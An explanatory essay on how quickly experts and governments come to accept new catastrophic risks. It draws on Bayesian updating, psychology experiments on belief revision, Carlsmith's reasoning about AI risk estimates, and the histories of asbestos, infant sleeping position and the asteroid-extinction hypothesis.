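# How quickly experts and societies accept a new catastrophic risk

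## What it means to revise the estimate of a danger

A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill a large part of humanity. Researchers who run forecasting surveys usually define a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Nuclear war, a large asteroid impact and an engineered pandemic are standard examples, and in recent years many researchers and some governments have added advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Events on that scale are too rare for anyone to calculate their probability from past cases, so people estimate it from indirect evidence and revise the estimate when the evidence changes. Some revisions have taken days and others decades. The speed matters because governments seldom act against a danger that the relevant experts do not yet believe in.

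### New causes and new instances

In early 2025 astronomers thought that asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The European Space Agency (ESA) put the probability at 1.2% on 29 January and 1.8% on 6 February. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, the estimate peaked at 2.8% on 18 February, and observations with the Very Large Telescope halved it the next day. ESA (2025) reported in its running log of the case that the estimate was down to 0.001% by 25 February.

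The official estimate of the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth fell by a factor of 2,800 in a week. Astronomers could revise it that quickly because they already agreed that asteroids hit planets, so 2024 YR4 was a new instance of a known danger. They also already had a method for calculating the probability of impact from telescope observations, a public scale of severity (the Torino scale, on which 2024 YR4 dropped from 3 to 0), and an international warning network that took up the case and then closed it.

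A newly recognised cause is much harder to deal with, because people have to accept that the mechanism exists before they can argue about its probability. Such acceptance is recent, according to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on human extinction. Most scientists rejected the idea that any species could die out until the zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that certain bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Until the second half of the 20th century, scientists agreed on no mechanism that could wipe out humanity except the second law of thermodynamics, under which the universe slowly runs out of usable energy. When someone proposes a new mechanism, there is usually no agreed method for estimating its probability and no agency responsible for trying. The speed with which the estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 was revised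 is therefore poor evidence of how fast experts could accept a new mechanism.

### Dating belief, attention and action

We measure delay from the *early warning*, which is the first published, evidence-based statement that a particular hazard exists. This excludes speculation. Lord Byron reportedly worried that a comet would one day destroy humanity, and Beard and Torres trace the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. Neither man had observations that could have persuaded an astronomer or an engineer, and counting from 1863 would make every later expert look unreasonably slow.

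The *recognition lag* is the time from the early warning to acceptance by most of the relevant experts. The *response lag* is the time from that acceptance to the first binding measure, such as a law or a treaty. If a warning appears in 1970, most experts accept it by 1980 and a legislature passes a law in 1985, the recognition lag is ten years and the response lag is five. If the legislature had passed the law in 1978, the response lag would be minus two years. The ozone layer is the best-known case of a negative response lag.

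Both lags are less certain than they look. Expert acceptance rarely has a date, so historians have to infer one from surveys, consensus reports or when opponents stopped publishing, and decide whose opinion was relevant. The sample of cases is also biased by hindsight, because people look for early warnings of hazards that proved real but seldom revisit fears that came to nothing. One such fear was that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which scientists quickly dismissed.

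People's beliefs about a danger, their attention to it and their actions can change at different times, so each needs its own date. When attention to the asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked, ESA put the chance of an impact at 2.8%, which was easily enough to justify some telescope time even though a miss was far more likely. Sometimes every specialist in a field accepts a hazard that no minister has heard of. A triggering incident, meaning a visible event that draws attention to a hazard already described, can get wide news coverage without giving specialists new information. A historian who gives one date for when "the world woke up" has probably picked the peak of attention, which may be years before or after the change in belief or the first law.

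### Bayes' rule and the speed of an update

An *update* is a change in the probability someone gives to a claim, made in response to evidence. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how large it should be. The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule reads:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

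The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A scientist who gives 1 chance in 1,000 to the claim that some mechanism could cause a catastrophe has odds of 1 to 999. To reach 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, she has to multiply her odds by 999/9, which is 111. One finding with a likelihood ratio of 111 would be enough, and so would two independent findings with ratios of about 10.5 each, since 10.5 × 10.5 is roughly 110. A positive laboratory result has a ratio of 10.5 if the test comes out positive 84% of the time when the claim is true and 8% when it is false. The first positive result would raise her estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, and the second would raise it to just under 10%.

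Tests of that quality are ordinary, and researchers can complete two in one season. It is harder to make the tests independent, so that the second result is as strong evidence for someone who already knows the first as it would be on its own. Two papers that analyse the same data, or two simulations built on the same doubtful assumption, are not independent. The first few studies of a newly proposed hazard often have much of their data or many of their assumptions in common.

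Still, probability theory sets no minimum time for a large revision. Between 18 and 25 February 2025 the telescopes supplied evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 2,900 against an impact, and ESA lowered its estimate accordingly. Where experts have taken decades, the cause must be slow or conflicting evidence, the way people weigh evidence, or scientific communities' resistance to unwelcome claims.

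### How far a consistent reasoner can expect to move

Bayes' rule also requires a person's probability today to equal the average of the probabilities she may hold later, each weighted by its chance. If she thinks she is equally likely to put the danger at 20% or 40% next year, her estimate should be 30% now. If she expects her estimate to rise on average but does not raise it now, she is failing to use information she already has. This failure is called *predictable updating*.

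The constraint applies to the average change in an estimate, so a person can still predict which way the estimate will probably move. People often misstate the constraint as ruling this out. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, can be 99% sure that her confidence will rise by one point. The 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points balances this exactly, so the average change is zero.

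If a reasoner now gives a danger probability *p*, the chance *r* that her estimate will ever reach some higher value *q* is at most *p*/*q*. This is because, if she stops looking at evidence once her estimate reaches *q*, she ends at *q* or above with probability *r* and at zero or above otherwise. The average of her final estimates is then at least *r* × *q*, and that average must equal *p*. She can therefore give no more than a 50% chance to her estimate ever doubling, and no more than 10% to its ever growing tenfold.

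The scientist who starts at 1 in 1,000 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10%. The two-test update above is therefore legitimate but should be rare, and the danger should usually turn out not to be real. If 1,000 proposed dangers each have a true chance of 1 in 1,000, on average one is real. A well-calibrated community will see at most about ten of them climb to 10%, and nine of those ten will turn out harmless. Experts who revise quickly will spend a fair amount of time worrying about things that never happen, but this drawback does not show that they reasoned badly.

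The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth is a real example of an estimate that followed a foreseeable path. On 6 February, when the estimate was 1.8%, ESA wrote that it expected the number to rise and then fall if the asteroid behaved like earlier discoveries. Early observations leave a wide region of possible positions, with Earth somewhere inside it. As the region shrinks, Earth takes up a larger share of it and the probability rises, then drops sharply once the region no longer includes Earth. The bound allows such an expectation as long as the expected rise is modest. Starting from 1.8%, the estimate had at most a 64% chance of ever reaching 2.8%.

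### Carlsmith on the gut and the argument

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to AI and to himself. Each time a company released a better AI system, he saw people who had not been worried about losing control of AI become worried. That makes sense only for people who were surprised by the progress, and many had expected systems of about that quality. Carlsmith thought he had made the mistake too. In a 2021 report, he had put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together, these figures implied that once such systems existed, he would expect to feel about 92% safe. When he imagined that time, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

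According to Carlsmith, people's gut feelings lag behind the arguments they accept. A young man who enlists may sincerely say that he expects the trenches to be terrible and some of his friends to die, but not feel it in his gut until he is there. Carlsmith himself had accepted for years that language models would improve fast, but he was still shaken when he first used one of the new ones.

In his hypothetical, someone is 80% sure that a coming AI system will be frighteningly capable. She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, so her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But a frighteningly capable system still feels remote, so she uses 20% instead of 50% for the chance of catastrophe in that case, and gets 18%. When the system comes out and is as capable as she expected, her estimate jumps to 50%. A bettor who foresaw this jump when she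 did not could profit by getting her to agree now to sell insurance at a price she will later find far too low.

The same argument catches people who are waiting for authority. Suppose someone says he will stay below 1 in 1,000 until a leading journal publishes the case for the danger. If he gives such a paper a 10% chance of appearing, and would go above 1% on reading it, then he should be above 1 in 1,000 today. This bears directly on the recognition lag. Anyone who can foresee that the experts will probably come round has a reason to move before they do. (How AI specialists' own estimates have in fact moved is a matter for survey evidence.)

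Carlsmith allows that some people can properly expect to grow more worried for a while. Suppose a boatman thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is deadly. He puts his risk of death at 8%. He expects to see a sign a mile downstream if the river is clear. There will probably be no sign, and his estimate will then rise to 10%. It should not rise to 50% if the river looks as he expected. Carlsmith also cautions that people should not always trust the estimate they will make when they are more frightened. A person with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once she is on board, and she is right to ignore that in advance.

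The bound also assumes that people start with a settled probability, and they often don't. Someone asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato may answer 1 in 10^50 and, a moment later, 1 in 10^40. Under the bound, such an increase should be almost impossible, but it happened because she made up both numbers. Carlsmith advises people who find that their old estimate was far too low to admit the error and move all the way to the new one. Lowering the new estimate to bring it closer to the old one adds a second mistake. He thinks embarrassment, group loyalty and status hold people back more than respect for their earlier numbers does.

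### What experiments show about human updating

Psychologists can measure whether people revise an estimate by the right amount if they build a situation in which the correct answer is known. The first large programme of this kind ran at the University of Michigan, on a US Air Force contract. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) described a very simple version. An experimenter showed five students one bag picked at random from ten. Each bag held 100 poker chips, mostly red or mostly blue, in a 70–30 or a 60–40 split. The students knew the split and how many of the ten bags were of each type. The experimenter drew 20 chips one at a time, putting each back, and after every draw the student gave the probability that the bag was mostly red. Each student did this for 24 sequences of draws.

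With a 70–30 bag, each red chip drawn beyond the number of blue ones multiplies the odds by 7/3, so a surplus of six gives a likelihood ratio of about 160, more than the scientist in the worked example needed. Where Bayes' rule gave a probability above 0.999 (odds of more than 999 to 1), the students typically answered between 0.80 and 0.90 (odds of 4 to 1 to 9 to 1). Edwards called this insufficient revision "conservatism". One student facing a 70–30 bag gave the answers a perfect reasoner would have given for a bag with 51 to 55 red chips in every hundred.

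In *Conservatism in human information processing*, a paper that first appeared in 1968, Edwards (2013) estimated that people need two to five observations to revise an estimate as far as one observation should take them. This conservatism also appeared in a harder task with a mock radar screen and four hypotheses. To test whether students were avoiding the end of a scale that stops at 100%, another experiment let some of 15 students answer in odds, which have no upper limit. Those students did better but were still conservative. Edwards thought that people judged each item of evidence well and mainly went wrong in combining the items. He proposed that commanders let experts judge the separate items and leave the multiplication to a computer.

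Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism shrank as each chip became less informative, and Edwards had already seen students revise their estimates too far when the evidence was nearly worthless. Few researchers followed this up. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, examined a survey of 21 papers on the standard design and found that none of those using a single draw had tested a signal that pointed the right way less than 60% of the time.

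In one experiment, 500 online participants judged which of two decks a card came from. One deck held more spades, the other more diamonds. Each participant saw the suit of one card and estimated the chance that it came from either deck. By changing the mix of suits, the experimenters produced 16 strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios from about 1.02 to 20. Nearly everyone adjusted their estimate in the right direction, but the size of the adjustment varied too little with the strength of the evidence. Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. On average, they judged the strength correctly when cards pointed to the right deck 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If *S* is the logarithm of the true ratio, the average participant behaved as if it were 0.88 × *S*^0.76.

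Augenblick and colleagues argue that people can tell which way a piece of news points but are unsure how strongly, so they shade their guess towards a middling strength, making too much of weak news and too little of strong news. A second card experiment, with unequal starting odds, gave the same pattern. So did a study of 500 basketball fans, who made too much of a basket in the first quarter and too little of one in the fourth. The researchers also studied real-money betting on about 260,000 sporting events and some 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in those markets, so they tested prices against the averaging rule, which implies that the squared changes in a consistent reasoner's estimate must add up, on average, to the uncertainty that the news removes. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and the news was weak. In the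 last two weeks of an options contract, when the news was strong, prices moved by the right amount or too little.

By the card formula, the scientist would treat each test's ratio of 10.5 as about 5.4. Her two tests would then raise her estimate to only about 3%, when they justify 10%, and she would need a third test to pass 10%. On Edwards's harsher figures, she would need between four and ten tests instead of two. This would delay her seriously if the tests come years apart and only a little if they come monthly, but it doesn't look like enough to explain a lag of decades by itself in either case. The extrapolation is also rough, because no participant in the card studies started from 1 in 1,000, and people react less to several signals than to a single signal of the same total strength.

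The form of the question also affects how far people revise their beliefs. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) found that participants given the same information for both tasks revised too little when inferring a hidden state of the world and too much when revising a forecast. "Does this mechanism exist?" is a question of the first sort, and "how many people will it kill by 2050?" is closer to the second, so a group of experts might underreact to evidence on the first question and overreact on the second.

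The card results may also not apply to a new cause of catastrophe. Augenblick and colleagues assume that people pay attention to the evidence and know which way it points. Both assumptions hold for someone told that an asteroid's predicted path has moved closer to Earth, but perhaps neither holds for someone reading the first paper on an unfamiliar mechanism. The model predicts that people who are unsure which way the evidence points will revise their estimates less.

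## Asbestos and infant sleeping position: warnings that took decades

The conservatism that Edwards measured would make a scientist run a few extra tests, but doctors and officials took decades to accept that asbestos dust scars the lungs and that babies who sleep on their fronts are more likely to die. Neither hazard threatened humanity as a whole, but historians know both cases in detail. Asbestos was a profitable industry, and some of its managers tried to suppress evidence, while no comparable industry depended on babies' sleeping position. A vested interest is therefore probably not needed to explain any delay that appears in both cases.

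### The factory inspectors' warning

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Miners began digging the white variety, chrysotile, at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had made more than 100 products from asbestos. In *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), Gee and Greenberg date the early warning to 1898. That year Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, named asbestos work as one of four dusty trades that plainly endangered health. A government medical inspector had put the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910, in annual reports that circulated widely among politicians. Nobody refuted or followed up these observations.

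In 1899 Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man told Murray that he was the only survivor of the ten people working in the carding room when he started there. Murray described the case to a government inquiry on industrial disease in 1906. He added that he had heard employers now took considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling the dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The committee left asbestos off its list of causes. Nobody checked the nine deaths or examined the other workers at the factory. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and officials largely ignored him too.

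Researchers exposed rats to asbestos dust in 1911. The British Factory Department pressed for exhaust ventilation, but its inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify going further. By 1918, insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers probably moved first because they needed only to suspect that a policy would lose money, while a department that wants to impose costs on factories must be able to defend its evidence.

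Cases then accumulated. Nellie Kershaw, an asbestos worker from Rochdale, died in 1924, and her doctor said he saw 10 to 12 such patients a year. A pathologist published her case, a doctor in Leeds found enough patients for a doctoral thesis, and two more medical papers appeared in 1928. The government then asked a medical inspector, Merewether, and a factory inspector, Price, to carry out the first health study of asbestos workers. They examined 363 people and reported in 1930 that about a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The share was 66% among those who had worked in the industry for 20 years or more, and zero among those with less than four years. The true figures were probably higher, because they examined only people still well enough to work. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust.

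Merewether's decisive survey took about two years. Gee and Greenberg think doctors could have followed up the warnings of 1898 to 1906 with long-term surveys at the time, so most of the 32 years between Deane's warning and Merewether's findings passed without anyone investigating.

### Latency, missing records and a mistaken inference

Murray's remark about cleaner factories ignored the delay between exposure and disease, an error that others repeated for most of the century. Asbestos diseases appear roughly 10 to 40 years after a worker first breathes the dust. If a factory cleans its air in 1930, the lung cancers that doctors find in 1935 come from the dirtier air of about 1910 to 1915, because lung cancer takes 20 to 25 years to develop. The managers can reply that conditions have improved, and no one can test the claim until the 1950s. By then the air is cleaner still, and the managers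 can give the same reply. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". As late as 1964, Knox, the company doctor at the asbestos manufacturer Turner Brothers, and his colleagues suggested that regulation might have completely eliminated the hazard to life at its Rochdale factory.

A study that finds no harm is strong evidence of safety only if it would probably have found harm had there been any. Suppose a ten-year study of a dangerous dust would miss the cancers 95% of the time, and a study of a harmless dust would find nothing 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, and should lower a 50% suspicion only to 49%. It is a mistake to treat such a result as settling the matter. In a later American study of insulation workers, the excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up.

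Missing records made the error harder to correct. Deane wrote in 1898 that only comparative mortality statistics would be convincing, and that inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to get them for a particular factory. Without such statistics, people judged the danger by the workers they could see, which left out those who had died. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade-union safety adviser, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party.

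Companies could also refuse to share their records. In the United States, the physician Irving Selikoff found asbestos diseases in 15 of 17 patients from one plant. The company denied him its records, so he used a trade union's instead. Of 392 workers with at least 20 years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and lung cancer was seven times as common as normal. In London, Newhouse used a hospital's pathology records from 1917 to 1964 to study 76 people with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. A third of the others had lived within half a mile of one asbestos factory.

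### From the cancer findings to a ban

Doctors in several countries reported lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s. The German authorities accepted in 1938 that asbestos was the cause and began to compensate victims in 1943. In Britain, Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its Rochdale workers in 1953. He found that those exposed for 20 years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955. The British government took another 30 years to accept lung cancer from asbestos as grounds for compensation, and then only for people who also had asbestosis.

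Smoking accounts for part of that delay. Lung cancer was still uncommon in the 1930s, so a cluster among asbestos workers stood out. By the 1950s cigarettes were causing so many cases that the effect of asbestos was harder to isolate. A 1979 study found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 10, and both together by more than 50.

Experts accepted the link with mesothelioma much faster. The disease is normally very rare, and no common habit such as smoking could also explain it. Sleggs, a South African doctor, noticed several cases around the asbestos mines in 1955 and sent some to a pathologist, Wagner. They traced the histories of 47 patients and found that all but two had earlier been exposed to asbestos, including people who had played on waste dumps as children. They published their findings in 1960, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos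 was the cause.

Governments responded slowly. The British rules of 1931 covered only parts of manufacturing and left out insulation workers and other users, who were at greater risk. Officials had brought only two prosecutions under the rules by 1968. New rules in 1969 set a dust limit that took no account of cancer. In 1982 a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who had mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months in an asbestos plant. The government then tightened the limits and began to license contractors. Denmark had already banned asbestos insulation in 1972, according to Kazan-Allen's *Chronology of Asbestos Bans and Restrictions*. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos from the start of 1986 and white asbestos in 1999. A European Union directive of July 1999 gave member states until 2005 to do the same.

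The asbestos industry clearly helped to prolong the delay. Cartels held back substitutes, although some American refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. But some doctors opposed a ban too. *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, argued in 1967 that asbestos could save more lives than it could endanger, and that banning all uses would be ludicrous.

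Gee and Greenberg quote an estimate that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965, soon after experts accepted the mesothelioma evidence, instead of in 1993, it would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved 41 billion guilders. The Dutch health ministry expected 52,600 victims and 67 billion guilders in costs between 1969 and 2030, so the earlier ban would have prevented nearly two-thirds of the harm. The estimate is best read as an upper figure, because it comes from a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, a campaigning group, and assumes that a government could have acted within a year or so of the experts' agreement.

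Efforts to ban asbestos are still unfinished. The last EU exemption, for equipment used in electrolysis, ended on 1 July 2025. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Current Asbestos Bans* listed 74 countries and territories in June 2026. China, India, Russia and Kazakhstan were not among them, though China and Russia prohibit some varieties. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989, but an appeals court overturned the ban in 1991. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Seeks Information to Develop TSCA Regulation for Legacy Uses* (2026), that defeat discouraged the agency from regulating existing chemicals for decades. In 2024, 126 years after Deane's report, the EPA issued a new rule against white asbestos. On 19 November 2026 the same court dismissed challenges to the rule from industry and health groups because none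 of them had shown a right to sue (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*), so the rule stands. The EPA has put off its proposal on asbestos already in buildings until June 2027.

### How babies came to sleep on their fronts

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, is the sudden death of an apparently healthy baby that remains unexplained after a thorough investigation. In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noted that two-thirds of babies who had supposedly suffocated were lying face down, although babies did not usually sleep that way at the time. Health officials began advising parents against the position. The next year a paediatrician, Woolley, covered babies' faces and found that a rubber sheet lowered the oxygen in the air they breathed but layers of blankets did not. He also objected that talk of suffocation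 made parents blame themselves. The officials' campaign soon ended. Woolley's experiment had cast doubt on one mechanism, but it could not show whether babies who slept on their fronts died more often.

Expert advice then shifted toward putting babies to sleep on their fronts. For *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) read 83 books and pamphlets on baby care from 1940 to 2002. Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* and the front in 1956. He later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke if it vomited. Other writers repeated the argument, and many recommended the front until 1988, though nobody had tested whether it was safer. *Suffocated prone* (Högberg and Bergström, 2000) describes how doctors in Sweden turned a hospital routine for patients into general advice for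 healthy babies.

### Dating the moment when the evidence was enough

Gilbert and colleagues asked when researchers could have discovered the mistake. They found 40 studies that compared the sleeping positions of babies who had died with those of healthy babies from the same community. Such studies yield an odds ratio. If the odds that a baby slept on its front rather than its back are three times as high among the babies who died as among the healthy babies, the odds ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means position made no difference.

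A cumulative meta-analysis shows how the evidence changed as studies were published. The analyst combines the first two studies, giving more weight to the more precise one, then adds the rest one at a time in order of publication, calculating a new average and margin of error each time. The evidence becomes statistically significant in the year when the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, first excludes 1.

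The combined evidence first showed a statistically significant difference in the risk of sudden infant death between front and back sleeping in 1970, after only two studies, one from London and one from Northern Ireland (odds ratio 2.93 for front sleeping, confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Gilbert and colleagues concluded that doctors could have known of the danger at least 15 years before they did.

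"Statistically significant" is a low bar, however, and Bayes' rule gives a better idea of how much the two studies should have changed a doctor's mind. On the usual normal approximation, a result with that interval can favour a real effect over no effect by at most about 13 to 1. A paediatrician who had given the idea a 10% chance could have moved to just under 60%. That isn't proof, but it was ample reason to stop recommending the position, since turning a baby over costs nothing, and to start a third study at once. The combined evidence of 1986, for front against all other positions, could favour an effect by about 1,200 to 1, which would have taken the same paediatrician to 99%. (These ratios allow for chance but not for biased data.)

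Between 1970 and 1986 nobody published a study on whether sleeping position affected the risk of cot death. Froggatt, who ran the Northern Irish study, doubted his result because it was statistically significant for babies' usual sleeping position but not for the position in which their parents found them dead. Bergman, an American researcher, reported that 85% of cot-death victims in a large study lay on their fronts, and said that living babies lay in similar positions, but gave no figures for them. Several teams collected data on position during these years but did not publish it until 1986 or later.

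The evidence available in 1970 was less clear than it looks in hindsight. The London study appeared in 1965, but its researchers did not publish the figures for each position until 1972, and then only as a bar chart. One of them gave Gilbert and colleagues the exact numbers decades later, so a reviewer in 1970 could not have done the calculation. She would also have had little reason to single out sleeping position. Researchers were considering infection, inhaled vomit and milk allergy, and anyone who tests 20 harmless factors at the usual 5% threshold should expect one to appear harmful by chance. The choice of comparison matters just as much. If the reviewer had compared sleeping on the front with all other positions, as several early researchers did, the danger would not have been clear until 1986.

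One feature of the method may have the opposite effect. Gilbert and colleagues set the margin of error at every step from the disagreement among all the studies that compared front with back (24 of the 40). Nobody could have known the extent of that disagreement in 1970. If the first two studies agreed better than the later ones did, a reviewer at the time would have found a narrower interval. McKee, Fulop and colleagues (1996), in *Preventing sudden infant deaths*, dated the first usable evidence to the early 1980s. A date between 1972 and 1986 seems fair.

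That range makes a large difference to the estimated number of deaths. Gilbert and colleagues assumed that, with better advice, the rate of cot deaths after the first month of life in England and Wales would have stayed at 0.6 per 1,000 births, its level in the year after the advice changed. Their calculation, which they call crude, gives 11,000 excess deaths between 1974 and 1991, or nearly 12 a week. They put the number in the United States, Australasia and the rest of Europe at 50,000 or more. At the same weekly average, counting from 1987 instead of 1974 gives about 3,000 deaths for England and Wales.

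The advice also made its harm harder to detect. Families who follow health advice tend to be better off and at lower risk for other reasons. These families put their babies to sleep on their fronts while experts recommended it, which made the position look safer than it was. Gilbert and colleagues found a combined odds ratio for front sleeping of 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones. If the true effect had been smaller, this bias could have hidden it completely.

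### Parents moved before the experts

In 1987 the paediatrician Peter Fleming and his team began a study of cot deaths in Avon, the English county around Bristol. Fleming (2018), in *The accidental epidemiologist*, recalls that he included sleeping position because an Australian colleague, Susan Beal, kept insisting on it and he thought it would be easy to rule out. Most British babies slept on their fronts, and his own group had shown that premature babies had more oxygen in their blood that way. Two years later the team found that babies who slept on their fronts were almost ten times as likely to die as those who slept on their backs. The team spent months looking for an error in its work. Reviewers were even more sceptical, and publication was delayed by more than a year, to July 1990.

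Fleming and his colleagues told local families, midwives and health visitors (nurses who visit parents at home) about the results in the summer and early autumn of 1989. By late autumn, the team could not find any front-sleeping babies for a second study. Cot deaths in Avon had fallen by more than half before the first paper came out.

Parents elsewhere were also changing how they put babies to sleep. Hilliard, Jenkins and colleagues (2007), in *Informal knowledge transfer in the period before formal health education programmes*, report that cot deaths in England and Wales fell steadily from 1988. In East Anglia, the share of babies sleeping on their fronts dropped from 37% to 19% between 1989 and 1990. Newspapers are very unlikely to have caused this, since of 249 articles on cot death in *The Times* and *The Guardian* from 1985 to 1991, only seven mentioned sleeping position before 1991.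 Writers in nursing journals expressed many doubts. Hilliard and colleagues suggest that mothers' groups and grandmothers who remembered the older practice may have spread the idea, but they admit this is a guess.

Leading British experts reportedly changed their minds in June 1991, when researchers from New Zealand presented similar results at a conference in France. In July the baby son of Anne Diamond, a television presenter, died of cot death. She learned of the advice given to parents in Avon and New Zealand and pressed the government to act. It launched a national campaign that winter. Cot deaths across the country fell from about 1,600 a year to fewer than 500. Acceptance was still uneven. An official of the health visitors' association called the new advice "an anathema to many health professionals". A later Scottish study, reported by the University of Cambridge, found that the campaign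 took up to 15 years to work in very deprived areas.

### How much of the delay the industry explains

| Hazard | Early warning | Most experts accept it | British response | Recognition lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1898 | 1930 | Dust rules, 1931 | 32 years | 1 year |
| Mesothelioma from asbestos | 1960 | 1964 | First ban, 1986 | 4 years | 22 years |
| Front sleeping | 1944 | 1991 | Public campaign, 1991 | 47 years | Under 1 year |

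The dates involve some judgement. Doctors had seen mesothelioma in the 1940s and 1950s in people exposed to asbestos, and the sleep campaign's advice had no legal force. Counting from 1970 instead of 1944 would cut the recognition lag for front sleeping to 21 years.

The long delays in recognizing the risks of asbestos and infant sleeping position look alike, and both can be explained without a vested interest. Gee and Greenberg describe no company suppressing evidence about asbestosis before 1930. For most of that time nobody counted the sick, just as nobody published on sleeping position between 1970 and 1986. In both cases the people in charge had a plausible reason to think current practice was safe, and the people harmed were hard to see in the available evidence.

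The asbestos industry had more influence after experts agreed on the danger than before. After 1964 the companies had profits to defend and the means to do so, and Britain took 22 years to ban any variety of asbestos and 35 to ban them all. It acted on infant sleeping position within months. Lobbying doesn't explain all of that difference, because replacing a cheap building material costs far more than laying a baby on its back. Companies also slowed recognition of the cancers somewhat by refusing to give Selikoff their records and leaving American experiments on mice unpublished. But even if every company had been candid from the start, someone would still have had to do the survey that Merewether and Price did in 1930.

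## Asteroid impacts: from the 1980 hypothesis to a survey of the sky

Scientists argued for about 30 years over whether an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, even though no industry profits from asteroid impacts and no profession had ever given the public bad advice about them. The US government began a systematic search for dangerous asteroids a little over halfway through those 30 years.

### Iridium in a centimetre of clay

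About 66 million years ago, at the end of the Cretaceous period, the dinosaurs died out along with about half of all genera (groups of closely related species). The physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel came across evidence of the cause while trying to measure how long a layer of clay near Gubbio in Italy had taken to settle. The clay is a centimetre thick and lies between the last limestone of the Cretaceous and the first of the next period, the Tertiary. The team hoped to work out the time from the amount of iridium in the clay. This metal is scarce in the Earth's crust and much more common in meteorites, so the iridium on a quiet seabed probably comes largely from a slow fall of meteorite dust, and a layer that took longer to settle should contain more of it.

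Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) reported in *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* that iridium rose about 30-fold in the clay at the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary, while none of the other 27 elements they measured as much as doubled relative to the general pattern. At the same boundary, iridium rose about 160-fold in Denmark and 20-fold in New Zealand.

The team then tested other explanations. Clay might collect iridium naturally, but two older clay layers nearby contained no detectable amount. The sea above the Danish site could have held only about a twentieth of the iridium found there. Ordinary crustal rock would have brought large amounts of other elements with it. An exploding star was a more serious candidate, but it should also have left plutonium-244, which decays so slowly that half would still be there. The team found none, using a method that could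 have detected a tenth of the expected amount. The two natural isotopes of iridium also occurred in the same proportions as elsewhere in the solar system, to within 1.5%.

That left an asteroid or something like it. Its mass follows from a short formula:

mass = *s* × *A* / *f*

Here *s* is the iridium under each square centimetre at Gubbio (8 billionths of a gram), *A* is the surface area of the Earth, and *f* is the share of iridium in a typical meteorite (half a millionth by weight). This gives a mass of about 74 billion tonnes. The team assumed that 22% of the debris spread around the world, based on the share of material from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa that reached the stratosphere. Dividing by 0.22 gives 340 billion tonnes, or a body 6.6 km wide. The Danish clay, which was richer in iridium, gave a width of 14 km, and the thickness of the clay gave 7.5 km. Asteroids about 10 km wide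 should hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, which fitted the five great extinctions of the past 570 million years. The team settled on a width of 10 km, give or take 4 km.

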